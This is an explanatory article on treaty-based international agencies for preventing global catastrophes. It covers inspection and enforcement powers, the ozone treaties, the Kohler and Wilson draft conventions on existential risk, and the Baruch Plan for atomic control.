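# Treaty-based international agencies for preventing global catastrophe: proposals, precedents and results

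## What treaty agencies are and what powers they can have

A treaty agency is a permanent international organization that states create or empower by treaty, with its own staff, budget and governing bodies. Examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the ban on chemical weapons; and the World Health Organization (WHO), whose International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. Governments and scholars have drafted plans for more such agencies since 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy. Some plans address a single danger, while others cover any danger large enough to threaten civilization. The proposed agencies differ mainly in how much power they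 would have, as do the existing ones.

### The risks in question

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, though the threshold for "severe" is a matter of convention. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set it at the death of a tenth of humanity. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing paper for the UN's disaster office, use the same figure but call it arbitrary and note that other researchers prefer a quarter. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, roughly 40 to 130 times the estimated 6 to 20 million killed by COVID-19.

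Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, set a much lower threshold of tens of millions of people adversely affected or costs in the trillions of dollars, which COVID-19 easily meets. The choice of threshold matters when designing an agency because its staff would have real events to respond to and learn from under the lower one, but would spend their careers preparing for something with almost no precedent under the higher one.

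An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN list of 302 hazards, surveyed experts and identified only ten that could escalate to a global scale, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and volcanic gases. They added climate change and artificial intelligence as processes that could make other hazards worse. Some of the choices are debatable, such as harmful algal blooms, but a list this short makes it conceivable that one agency could cover many hazards.

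### Why precautions at home are not enough

A country that scraps all its nuclear weapons could still starve if other countries use theirs. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, an effect researchers call nuclear winter. Pandemics also cross borders, so even a country with excellent laboratories depends on how carefully its neighbors run theirs.

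Countries also have an incentive to let others pay for prevention. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System*, treats human survival as a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a program costs one country $10 billion and averts $100 billion of expected damage worldwide, 2% of which would have fallen on that country. The program is worthwhile for the world, but the country would spend $10 billion to save itself $2 billion, so its government does better by waiting for someone else to act. Economists call this free riding. Day opens with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of a humanity-ending catastrophe within a century. Critics dispute that number, but the free-rider problem would remain even if the chance were one in a thousand.

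Distrust can also lead two governments to keep a weapon that both would prefer no one had, because neither can see what the other is doing. Biological weapons are especially hard to monitor, since a laboratory that makes them can use much the same equipment as one that makes vaccines.

Inspectors can reduce distrust between states, but they do much less to prevent free riding, because a state that stays outside the treaty benefits from the other states' restraint without paying dues or admitting inspectors.

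### Consent

Negotiators agree on a text, each state then decides whether to ratify it, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have done so. A state that has formally bound itself is called a state party. Under the general rule in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for other states without their consent.

As an exception, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, meaning a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as obligatory. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, whose ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war now applies even to countries that never joined the later conventions. Custom of this sort extends a prohibition but does not give inspectors the right to enter a non-party's factory.

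The countries most worth inspecting can decline to join a treaty, and most treaties let members leave after giving notice. The more intrusive the terms are, the fewer countries join. One way around this is a framework convention, which requires little at first and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements.

### How a typical agency is built

Most agencies have the same three organs. At the OPCW, a conference of all member states meets every year to settle policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 41 states meets more often and handles suspected breaches. A secretariat under a director-general employs the inspectors and does the daily work. The first two organs at the IAEA are the General Conference and a 35-member Board of Governors, and at the WHO they are the World Health Assembly and a 34-member Executive Board.

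This division of labor matters most when a state cheats. The inspectors, who are international civil servants, report what they saw. The council usually decides whether it amounts to non-compliance, and its members are governments with their own allies and trade interests.

Treaty agencies vary greatly in size. In a 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp put the OPCW's staff at around 500 and its annual budget at about €70 million. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapon at least as dangerous as chemical weapons, had no organization, only a three-person support unit.

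### A ladder of powers

Agencies can hold any of six powers, listed here roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

1. Collecting reports: the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention gathers yearly reports from governments about their laboratories and related activities.
2. Setting standards: the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO founded jointly with the UN's food agency, writes international food-safety standards.
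3. Routine inspection: IAEA inspectors visit declared nuclear plants and compare the operator's accounts with the material on site.
4. Short-notice investigation: a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of a site on the other's territory.
5. Attribution, an official finding of who carried out an attack: in 2018 the OPCW's members told its secretariat to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria.
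6. Penalties: parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that have not joined.

An agency can have a stronger power without having all the weaker ones. The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks, but it does not include routine inspections. The WHO sets standards and collects reports, and its Director-General can declare an international emergency, but it has no inspectors who may enter a country uninvited.

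The last power is to impose penalties, and it is mostly governments that use it. Under the ozone treaty, each party cut off trade at its own border. Rhodes and Kemp credit the treaty's success largely to those trade limits and to its enforcement mechanism. They may overstate this a little, since chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which made compliance cheap. Still, the trade limits directly discouraged free riding by making it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Few other agreements on catastrophic risks have anything similar. An agency acting alone can impose only modest penalties, such as suspending a state's vote or withdrawing technical help.

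For anything harsher, agencies usually turn to the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can decide that a situation threatens international peace and then order sanctions or authorize force. Its orders bind every UN member, including states that never joined the treaty in question, because all members accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. It can also set general rules this way, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. But a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it by voting against it. Any of the five can protect itself or a friendly state, however serious the violations inspectors report, so an agency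 that relies on the Council for enforcement cannot reliably act against the most heavily armed states.

### Which hazards have treaties

Rhodes and Kemp went through eight hazards and asked what international arrangements cover each of them.

| Hazard | Binding treaties in 2019 | Main gaps, according to Rhodes and Kemp |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and US-Russian limits | Arsenals still large enough for nuclear winter; little preparation for the aftermath |
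| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Two weapons conventions and the International Health Regulations | No verification of the biological ban; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | The 1992 framework convention and the agreements under it | Weak compliance; nothing on tipping points or on fossil fuel extraction |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | None directly; a 1976 treaty covers only military or hostile use | Rules for research and for deployment |
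| Artificial intelligence | None for its catastrophic uses | Advanced AI systems, autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | None specific to impacts, only general space law | Preparedness for an actual strike |
| Super-volcanic eruption | None | No organization with a mandate; no standard alert levels |
| Unknown risks | None | Foresight, and general capacity to respond |

They also found no central body with the power to coordinate responses across hazards, or even to look out for new ones.

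Treaty coverage turned out to be a poor guide to safety. Climate change has one of the densest sets of agreements of the risks listed, but Rhodes and Kemp cite median projections of roughly 2.6 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 despite them. No treaty deals specifically with asteroids, but detection and early warning work reasonably well through space agencies and expert groups connected to a UN committee. A likely reason is that nobody gains by hiding an asteroid. Where states have no motive to cheat, shared data and some steady funding can achieve a lot, and there is little need for inspectors.

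The lack of a motive to cheat cannot be the whole explanation, because volcanoes give no one a motive to cheat either, yet they get far less attention than asteroids. Rhodes and Kemp found this gap even though they put super-eruptions at about one in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one in several hundred thousand. Part of the gap is neglect. Another reason may be that engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, while no one can stop an eruption.

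Geoengineering shows how much it can matter whether a treaty decision is legally binding. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what looks like a moratorium on large-scale projects, but it has no legal force. Even a binding moratorium would not apply to the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, because it is not a party to the convention.

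The gradings are the two authors' qualitative judgments and don't measure how much worse things would be without each treaty. The survey is most useful as a guide to where law exists, though parts of it are now out of date.

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet because states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex.

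Legal limits on nuclear forces have weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no bilateral limit on those forces for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, while Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported the Kremlin's complaint about the delay.

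As Rhodes and Kemp broadly expected, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the conference promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status was left unsettled. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames both the Russian and US governments. Under a consensus rule, a single state can stop the others from even starting on a treaty, as well as decline to join one itself.

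### Five questions for every agency

An agency's formal powers do not settle whether it works, so the same five questions apply to every case that follows. Can its staff inspect any place they suspect, or only the sites a state has declared? Who must consent to an inspection, and can the suspect refuse or stall? What did the staff actually detect, and how much of it did spies, defectors or journalists report first? What followed a breach? Who pays for the agency's work? Rhodes and Kemp worried about funding even in the well-run case of asteroids, because much of the work depends on a few national funders, NASA above all, and could falter if a major partner withdrew.

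## Draft conventions on existential and global catastrophic risk

No treaty covers existential risk as a whole, but a few lawyers and research groups have drafted or outlined one. No state has joined any of these texts, so there are no inspection or enforcement results to assess yet. The texts can still be examined for who would decide, who could refuse and who would pay. Much depends on how well the drafters understood one of their favorite precedents, the treaties that protect the ozone layer.

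### The ozone treaties and the two-step method

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe regulating through framework conventions as a two-step process. Governments can adopt the convention while they still disagree about the substance, and they usually add the duties later in further treaties called protocols.

The first step on ozone was the Vienna Convention of 1985 (a different treaty from the 1969 Vienna Convention on treaty law). Its parties promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but accepted no limit on any chemical. They also set up a regular conference, a secretariat and a procedure for adopting protocols. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. The negotiators already had a forum, and in September 1987 they finished the Montreal Protocol. It required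 industrialized countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s.

Halving CFCs would not have been enough, so in 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialized countries up to 1996. An unusual clause in Article 2 helped them move this fast. Changes to a treaty normally bind only the states that ratify them, but this clause lets the parties vote to "adjust" the limits on a chemical already on the list. The new limit binds every party about six months later, including any that voted against it.

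Adding a new chemical falls outside the clause because it counts as an amendment, which needs ratification. The 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, therefore binds only the countries that accepted it. Under the original text, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority, and the states in favor also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The parties later replaced the consumption condition with separate majorities among developing and developed countries. Both rules prevented small states from outvoting the heavy users on their own, and in practice the parties have made their adjustments by consensus.

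Two other measures gave countries that might have preferred to stay out a reason to join. From 1990 parties stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them, although a non-party that could show it was keeping to the limits was exempt. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund through which industrialized countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, once the fund was available.

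The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) cited the protocol as evidence that states can resist the temptation to free ride even without a central enforcement body. This understates the role of the trade ban and the fund, which reduced that temptation.

The same two-step method has given weaker results elsewhere. A framework convention gives governments a place to negotiate, but the second step still depends on their willingness to take it. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, whose binding targets covered only industrialized countries and which the United States never ratified. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Governments never agreed on a voting rule for the climate conference, so it works by consensus and cannot tighten a country's target over that country's objection. The WHO's 2003 tobacco convention included more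 obligations from the start, with deadlines of three years for health warnings on packs and five for curbs on advertising, but only one protocol, on smuggling, has followed. Neither convention has a ban on trade with non-parties like the one for ozone.

### The Regulatory Institute's convention

The broadest draft is the Regulatory Institute's preliminary Convention on Existential Risks, on which the institute invited comments. The institute argues that negotiations take years while a dangerous technology can appear suddenly, and that a general treaty would already be in force when the next hazard arrived. It also argues that such a treaty could harmonize procedures across sectors and cover hazards that fall between existing treaties or combine several dangers.

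The institute also argues that someone has to monitor the oceans, because more than half of the globe's surface lies outside any state's control. It suggests that a laboratory using gene-editing methods that need little space could operate on a ship flying the flag of a weak state, or on a platform in shallow international waters. There is a legal gap, since a foreign warship may board a vessel on the high seas without permission only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, and running a dangerous laboratory is not one of them. It is less clear why anyone would use a ship when a rented building in a country with lax oversight would be cheaper and less conspicuous.

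The institute's founder, Manfred Kohler (2020), set out terms for such an agreement in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, an essay for the online journal The Regulatory Review. It would cover only "urgent" existential risks, meaning those that are about to become unmanageable or whose cost of reduction rises rapidly with delay. A panel of either experts or representatives of the parties would identify these risks by a qualified majority, meaning some fixed share above half. Each party would then have to counter the risk on its own territory, and ask others for help if it could not manage alone. If a party refused to act, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it.

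Kohler considers bodies such as the WHO and the IAEA too weak for this job, but his list includes neither a new agency with inspectors nor a budget. National governments would do the work and impose the penalties.

Kohler admits that the last two duties conflict with how treaties now work, and that a new agreement cannot override an older one unless all parties to the older one consent. He proposes that whenever states revise any agreement, on trade or anything else, they add an "existential risk sanction clause". It would let them suspend their obligations toward a party that fails to act against an urgent existential risk. If some signatories refused the clause, the rest would rescind the agreement and conclude a new one without them. Kohler argues that one major power could start this alone, and that states that refused to cooperate would lose more as the clause spread.

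This is the most practical part of the scheme, because it needs no worldwide conference. It also has a rough precedent in the human-rights clauses that the European Union has put into its trade and cooperation agreements since the 1990s, though the EU has used them sparingly and mostly to hold back aid. Governments seem reluctant to damage their own trade over another country's conduct, but they might be less reluctant if that conduct endangered them directly.

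The UN Charter prevails over any other treaty, so a convention could not by itself authorize some parties to use force against another, however many states joined it. To bomb a laboratory in another member state, for example, they would still need the Security Council's approval or a claim of self-defense.

### Would states give up more to avert extinction?

The institute's case depends entirely on a guess that states might be "more ready to give up state sovereignty" for an existential risk than for an ordinary one. It points out that existing treaties protect territory and sovereignty strongly because they are based on ordinary risks. A treaty on existential risk could protect them less.

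A government that expects a hazard to kill its own population has less reason to treat prevention as a favor to others, and powers that apply only in an extreme emergency constrain it little in normal years. African states accepted such a power in 2000, when the African Union's founding treaty gave the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's security council authorized a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke that right if the government refused. Burundi refused, and within two months the heads of state had dropped the plan. So governments will agree in advance to give up some sovereignty in grave enough cases, but using the power is harder.

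The chemical and biological weapons treaties also count against the guess that states concede more as the stakes rise. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, even though an engineered germ could spread around the world and a nerve agent cannot. Ease of checking and commercial secrecy seem to have mattered more than the number of people who could die.

Parties to a convention on all existential risks would also give other states power over industries or weapons that nobody has identified yet. When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they knew which chemicals they were restricting and roughly which factories would be harmed. Under a general convention, a state hosting a new hazard could argue that it was serious but not existential, and so fell outside the treaty. Kohler himself notes that people dispute whether nuclear war and climate change are existential.

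Also, not every concession of this sort is desirable. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that scholars of existential risk have embraced the logic of security too readily, and that this logic can lead to pervasive global surveillance. Constant monitoring of the oceans for hidden laboratories would be a step toward such surveillance.

### Grant Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

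A 2013 proposal by Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is narrower but provides for far more institutions and procedures. His paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, proposes a treaty that would first cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, with room to add other technologies. Wilson wants a single treaty because he expects the technologies to merge, and because research banned in one country can move to another. For example, an American physicist who hoped to clone a human had threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States forbade it.

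Wilson's proposed treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may or should act against a serious hazard before the science is certain. Existing treaties vary in how strongly they apply it. Under the climate convention, the principle means only that parties should not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. World trade rules let a country restrict imports when the evidence about a health risk is insufficient, but do not require it to. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, parties must act in the interest of the species when they are unsure. Wilson wants precaution to be mandatory because, if national standards differed, everyone would be exposed to the risks allowed by the laxest.

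In his scheme, a body of experts would decide whether the data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology exceeded the acceptable level of risk. If so, all parties would have to regulate or even stop it, and the burden of proof would pass to its developers. If no research could establish the probability of a disaster, the experts could still require precautions against the worst case, provided the cost was modest. For instance, they could restrict the synthesis of a highly lethal virus until researchers had shown that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale.

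The body would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. Wilson models its authority on the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could issue permits, ban products and set safety rules for laboratories. Those doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register, give notice of regulated activities and open their records to international inspectors. Wilson endorses the biologist George Church's suggestion that DNA synthesizers carry electronic locators and software that blocks dangerous sequences. Unsafe facilities would face substantial fines, and governments that failed to regulate them would be liable for any significant damage. Wilson would also limit the number of laboratories to what regulators can supervise.

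Citizens could also bring cases, either in national "science courts" or in an international court. Wilson drew this idea from the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Judges were poorly equipped to weigh a remote chance of global disaster, and CERN's scientists had assessed the risks of their own machine. The collider turned out to be harmless, which makes it a weak argument for a court that could have stopped it, but the complaint about people assessing their own risks is still sound.

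The voting rule is the weak point of Wilson's proposal. The experts could draft a change to the treaty, such as adding a new technology, and a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties would make it binding on all. Wilson presents this as modeled on the Montreal Protocol, but the parties to that treaty can adjust only the limits on chemicals already listed, and adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state may decline. Wilson's version would let a majority extend the treaty to a whole new industry in countries that voted no, which none of the precedents he cites allows.

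He suggested placing the treaty under the United Nations, or perhaps the WHO. Wilson and Baum (2013) went through the options in more detail in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*.

| Possible host | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only states and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda |
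| UN Economic and Social Council | Broad remit; works with over 3,500 non-governmental organizations | Only a state can propose treaty text; a minor player in treaty-making |
| WHO | Already works on genetic engineering | Tight budget; AI and geoengineering lie outside its remit |
| UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency | Works on the ethics of new technologies | Usually prefers non-binding texts |
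| OECD, a group of developed economies | Scientific and economic weight | Only 34 members at the time |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience with the ozone and hazardous-waste treaties | Engineered viruses and AI seem to lie outside its remit |
| A new body | Could include several agencies, experts and campaign groups | An existing organization or a conference would have to create it |

Wilson and Baum leaned toward a new body that would study the technologies before drafting a convention. This resembles the ozone sequence, but the ozone negotiators suspected a specific cause from the beginning.

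### A new hazard, step by step

Suppose a company in the fictional country of Arcadia grows a bacterium that human immune systems fail to recognize, and one of its scientists concludes that a leak could spread worldwide. Arcadia and 119 other states belong to a convention modeled on Kohler's proposal. Kohler does not specify the size of the qualified majority, so this example assumes two-thirds. It also assumes that government representatives sit on the panel.

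1. Someone has to raise the alarm. Kohler's list contains no duty to report and no right to inspect. Arcadia can keep quiet, and the process then starts only if the scientist or a foreign intelligence service speaks up.
2. The panel votes on whether the bacterium is an urgent existential risk. Arcadia has no veto, but 41 of the 120 members can block the finding, and it can look for them among its allies and among states that want the same technology. A panel of experts would be harder to lobby, though Arcadia could still withhold samples and dispute the evidence.
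3. If the vote passes, Arcadia must counter the risk on its territory. This is the first binding measure. Arcadia can comply on paper, by tightening its laboratory rules while the company carries on, because Kohler names nobody to judge whether it has done enough.
4. If Arcadia cannot cope alone, it must ask for help. It can insist that it is coping. Kohler expects some states to turn down foreign assistance out of pride or concern for their sovereignty.
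5. The other parties can now try to compel Arcadia, mainly by suspending agreements that contain the sanction clause. Arcadia can absorb the losses, retaliate or, if the final text allows withdrawal as most treaties do, leave.

Wilson's treaty would close some of these loopholes. The company would already have registered its laboratory, and inspectors could ask for its records. The experts could order a halt without a vote of governments, and Arcadia would need the support of at least a majority of the parties to overturn the order. A court could then impose penalties. But inspectors would have no means of forcing entry to the laboratory if they were refused access.

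Under either plan, the simplest way for Arcadia to refuse is never to join. The sanction clause could still affect Arcadia through its trade agreements, but only if it had accepted the clause in those agreements or its partners were willing to abandon them.

### The 2017 report and treaties for extreme outcomes

The Global Priorities Project, based in Oxford, looked for steps that governments might realistically take next. With help from more than 50 researchers and policymakers, its team collected 107 ideas, cut them to 17, then to six, and recommended three, none of which is a general treaty. The three are rules for research on solar geoengineering, international planning and exercises for engineered pandemics, and efforts to build international attention to existential risk.

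The third recommendation raised the possibility of a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. It would start as a small team inside an existing UN body, connect researchers with the relevant agencies and alert the UN system to sudden dangers. The team recognised that a weak office might lead everyone else to feel that the problem was no longer their responsibility. It also considered making reckless exposure of the world to extinction a crime against humanity, but did not recommend this because amending the International Criminal Court's statute would be difficult and key states had not ratified the statute.

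The ideas it dropped included a "tail-risk" climate treaty, under which governments would agree to act decisively if warming became extreme, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the 2019 survey of treaties by hazard, has also argued for treaties aimed at extreme outcomes. Such treaties are attractive because governments that will not pay for deep emission cuts today might still promise to make them if things turn out far worse than expected. Most governments think they will never have to keep that promise.

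It is hard to choose what should trigger a convention's duties. The Global Priorities Project cites a lag of 25 to 50 years between emissions and the resulting warming, and an estimate that 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide would remain in the air a thousand years later. If the trigger is a measured temperature, say 4°C, much of the further warming will already be on its way when the duties begin. An earlier signal, such as a surge of methane from thawing permafrost, would leave time to act, but governments would argue over what it meant.

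The value of such a treaty also depends on how likely extreme outcomes are. The project quotes an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that a medium-high emissions path carries about a 10% chance of eventual warming of 6°C. Later research has made such extreme warming look less likely, but not impossible. The trigger would matter even more for a fast engineered pandemic, because a state might have only days to keep its promise.

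### Objections and replies

Critics complain first about scope. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, which rests on ethical assumptions most people do not share. Lawyers have the more practical worry that a state needs to know what it is promising. The category can be very broad. The InterAction Council's *Strategy X-EXIST* (2024), a draft plan from a group of former heads of government, covers risks from asteroids to inequality and food insecurity. Wilson names three technologies and allows additions by vote. Kohler leaves the classification to his panel. This settles who decides but gives governments little idea of what they are accepting.

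A new agency could also duplicate the work of existing ones. The WHO already handles outbreaks and the IAEA nuclear material, and both would resist a new body with overlapping powers. The Regulatory Institute replies that separate treaties cannot produce common procedures. Wilson adds that the existing treaties on biology would need radical rewriting, because their drafters did not have global catastrophes in mind. Rhodes and Kemp partly support them, calling the present arrangements fragmented and insufficient. These arguments are persuasive for hazards that no agency covers, such as volcanic eruptions, but much less so for nuclear inspections, where a general body would have to rebuild expertise that the IAEA already has.

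A treaty that nearly 200 governments can accept may commit them to very little. The Global Priorities Project concedes that general principles are easier to agree on than specific actions but sometimes less effective. Even a modest ban takes time. The protocol against blinding laser weapons entered into force 12 years after a state first raised the subject. Wilson proposes majority voting, but states would have to agree unanimously, or nearly so, to adopt it. Kohler would let willing states go ahead without the rest, which gives a stronger treaty but may leave out a country whose laboratories pose the risk.

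Non-binding guidelines, or "soft law", would avoid these negotiations. But a writer at the Technology Liberation Front (2020), a blog that generally favors soft law, accepted that it "simply will not cut it" in some cases, which may include existential threats.

The hardest objection to answer is that no state has offered to sponsor a general convention. As Wilson and Baum point out, a campaign group cannot submit treaty text at the UN. The Regulatory Institute asked its readers to lobby for its draft or to found an organization that would, because it could not take on that role itself. A campaign for an AI treaty had the same problem. Guerreschi's *Time to face defeat renew and regroup to come back stronger* reports that seven states showed interest but only one, a small one, joined. A small state can start the process, as Malta did when it put climate change on the General Assembly's agenda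 in 1988, but it cannot supply the consent of the countries that have the dangerous technology. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* predicts that no major power will restrict itself in advance while its adversaries continue. Wilson and Baum answer that relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe might create the will, though only the campaigning can be planned.

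### What governments have taken up

No government has publicly adopted the Regulatory Institute's draft, Kohler's sanction clause or Wilson's treaty. Other well-known contributions do not include treaty text. Toby Ord's essay for the UN Development Programme, reproduced in part in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, considers what institutions humanity would need. A project at the University of Freiburg, where Silja Voeneky teaches international law, examines states' responsibilities and ways to reduce the risks without stifling legitimate research. Most of the newer drafts, including the fifteen articles in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), deal only with AI.

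Finland came closest to sponsoring this kind of work. Its foreign ministry paid for the 2017 report and hosted one of the workshops. Parts of that report's agenda have since appeared at the UN, though not necessarily because of it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. UNDRR, the UN's disaster office, commissioned a further study of existential risk, published in 2025. On geoengineering, Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for an assessment in 2019 and an expert group in 2024, both far short of a treaty. It withdrew both proposals when governments could not agree.

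## Proposals for an authority above states, from the Baruch Plan to the New Shape Prize

Kohler's convention and Wilson's treaty would both leave a suspect government in physical control of its own laboratories. Some older proposals would have removed that control by giving an international body its own mines, police or parliament. The United States made the most serious of these proposals in 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb.

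### Why the atomic planners distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful, and the US State Department needed a position to take there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired the group, whose other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The result is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

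Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started out looking for an inspection system that would work. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail as long as governments ran their own atomic plants. Much of the work needed to make a bomb is the same as the work needed to make electricity, so a treaty that banned bombs but allowed governments to generate atomic power would depend largely on their keeping their promises. Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

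The consultants also doubted that inspectors could keep up with new technology. Inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so the agency would have to do advanced research of its own. Even a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought few able people would want such a job, and that Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone.

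Their alternative relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so that a body controlling all the uranium would control every route to a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissionable material. Governments and companies could still operate power stations and research reactors under license, using "denatured" fuel supposedly unfit for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible, although people then believed it was.

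Ownership by the Authority would have made the inspectors' job much easier. Under an ordinary ban, an inspector who finds a uranium plant still has to work out what it is for. If only the Authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever purpose its operators claim.

The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, none would have a large head start. The scheme would have given other states warning time but left them to decide how to respond. The IAEA, founded in 1957, instead inspects plants owned by governments and companies, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

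### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he changed it. His speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the Authority but made punishment central. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five offenses: possessing a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, willfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its license. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the consultants had recommended nothing like these automatic penalties.

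Baruch feared that a government which seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto, but only for atomic violations.

It was never clear who would carry out the punishment. A paper in the National Library of New Zealand quotes the UN commission's first report, which said that no government could veto the control agency's work, but adds that the commission's reports never explained how the agency would relate to the Security Council. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all thought Baruch was focusing on the wrong issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and changing the voting rule would not make that war less terrible. This seems right about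 the United States and the Soviet Union. Waiving the veto would have mattered more if the violator were a small state with a powerful friend on the Council.

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a proposal of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The Authority owns and runs it | The Authority controls supplies, but private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
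| Plants making bomb material | The Authority | The Authority | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date set | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violators | No automatic penalties | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Punished under each country's own law; the veto stays |

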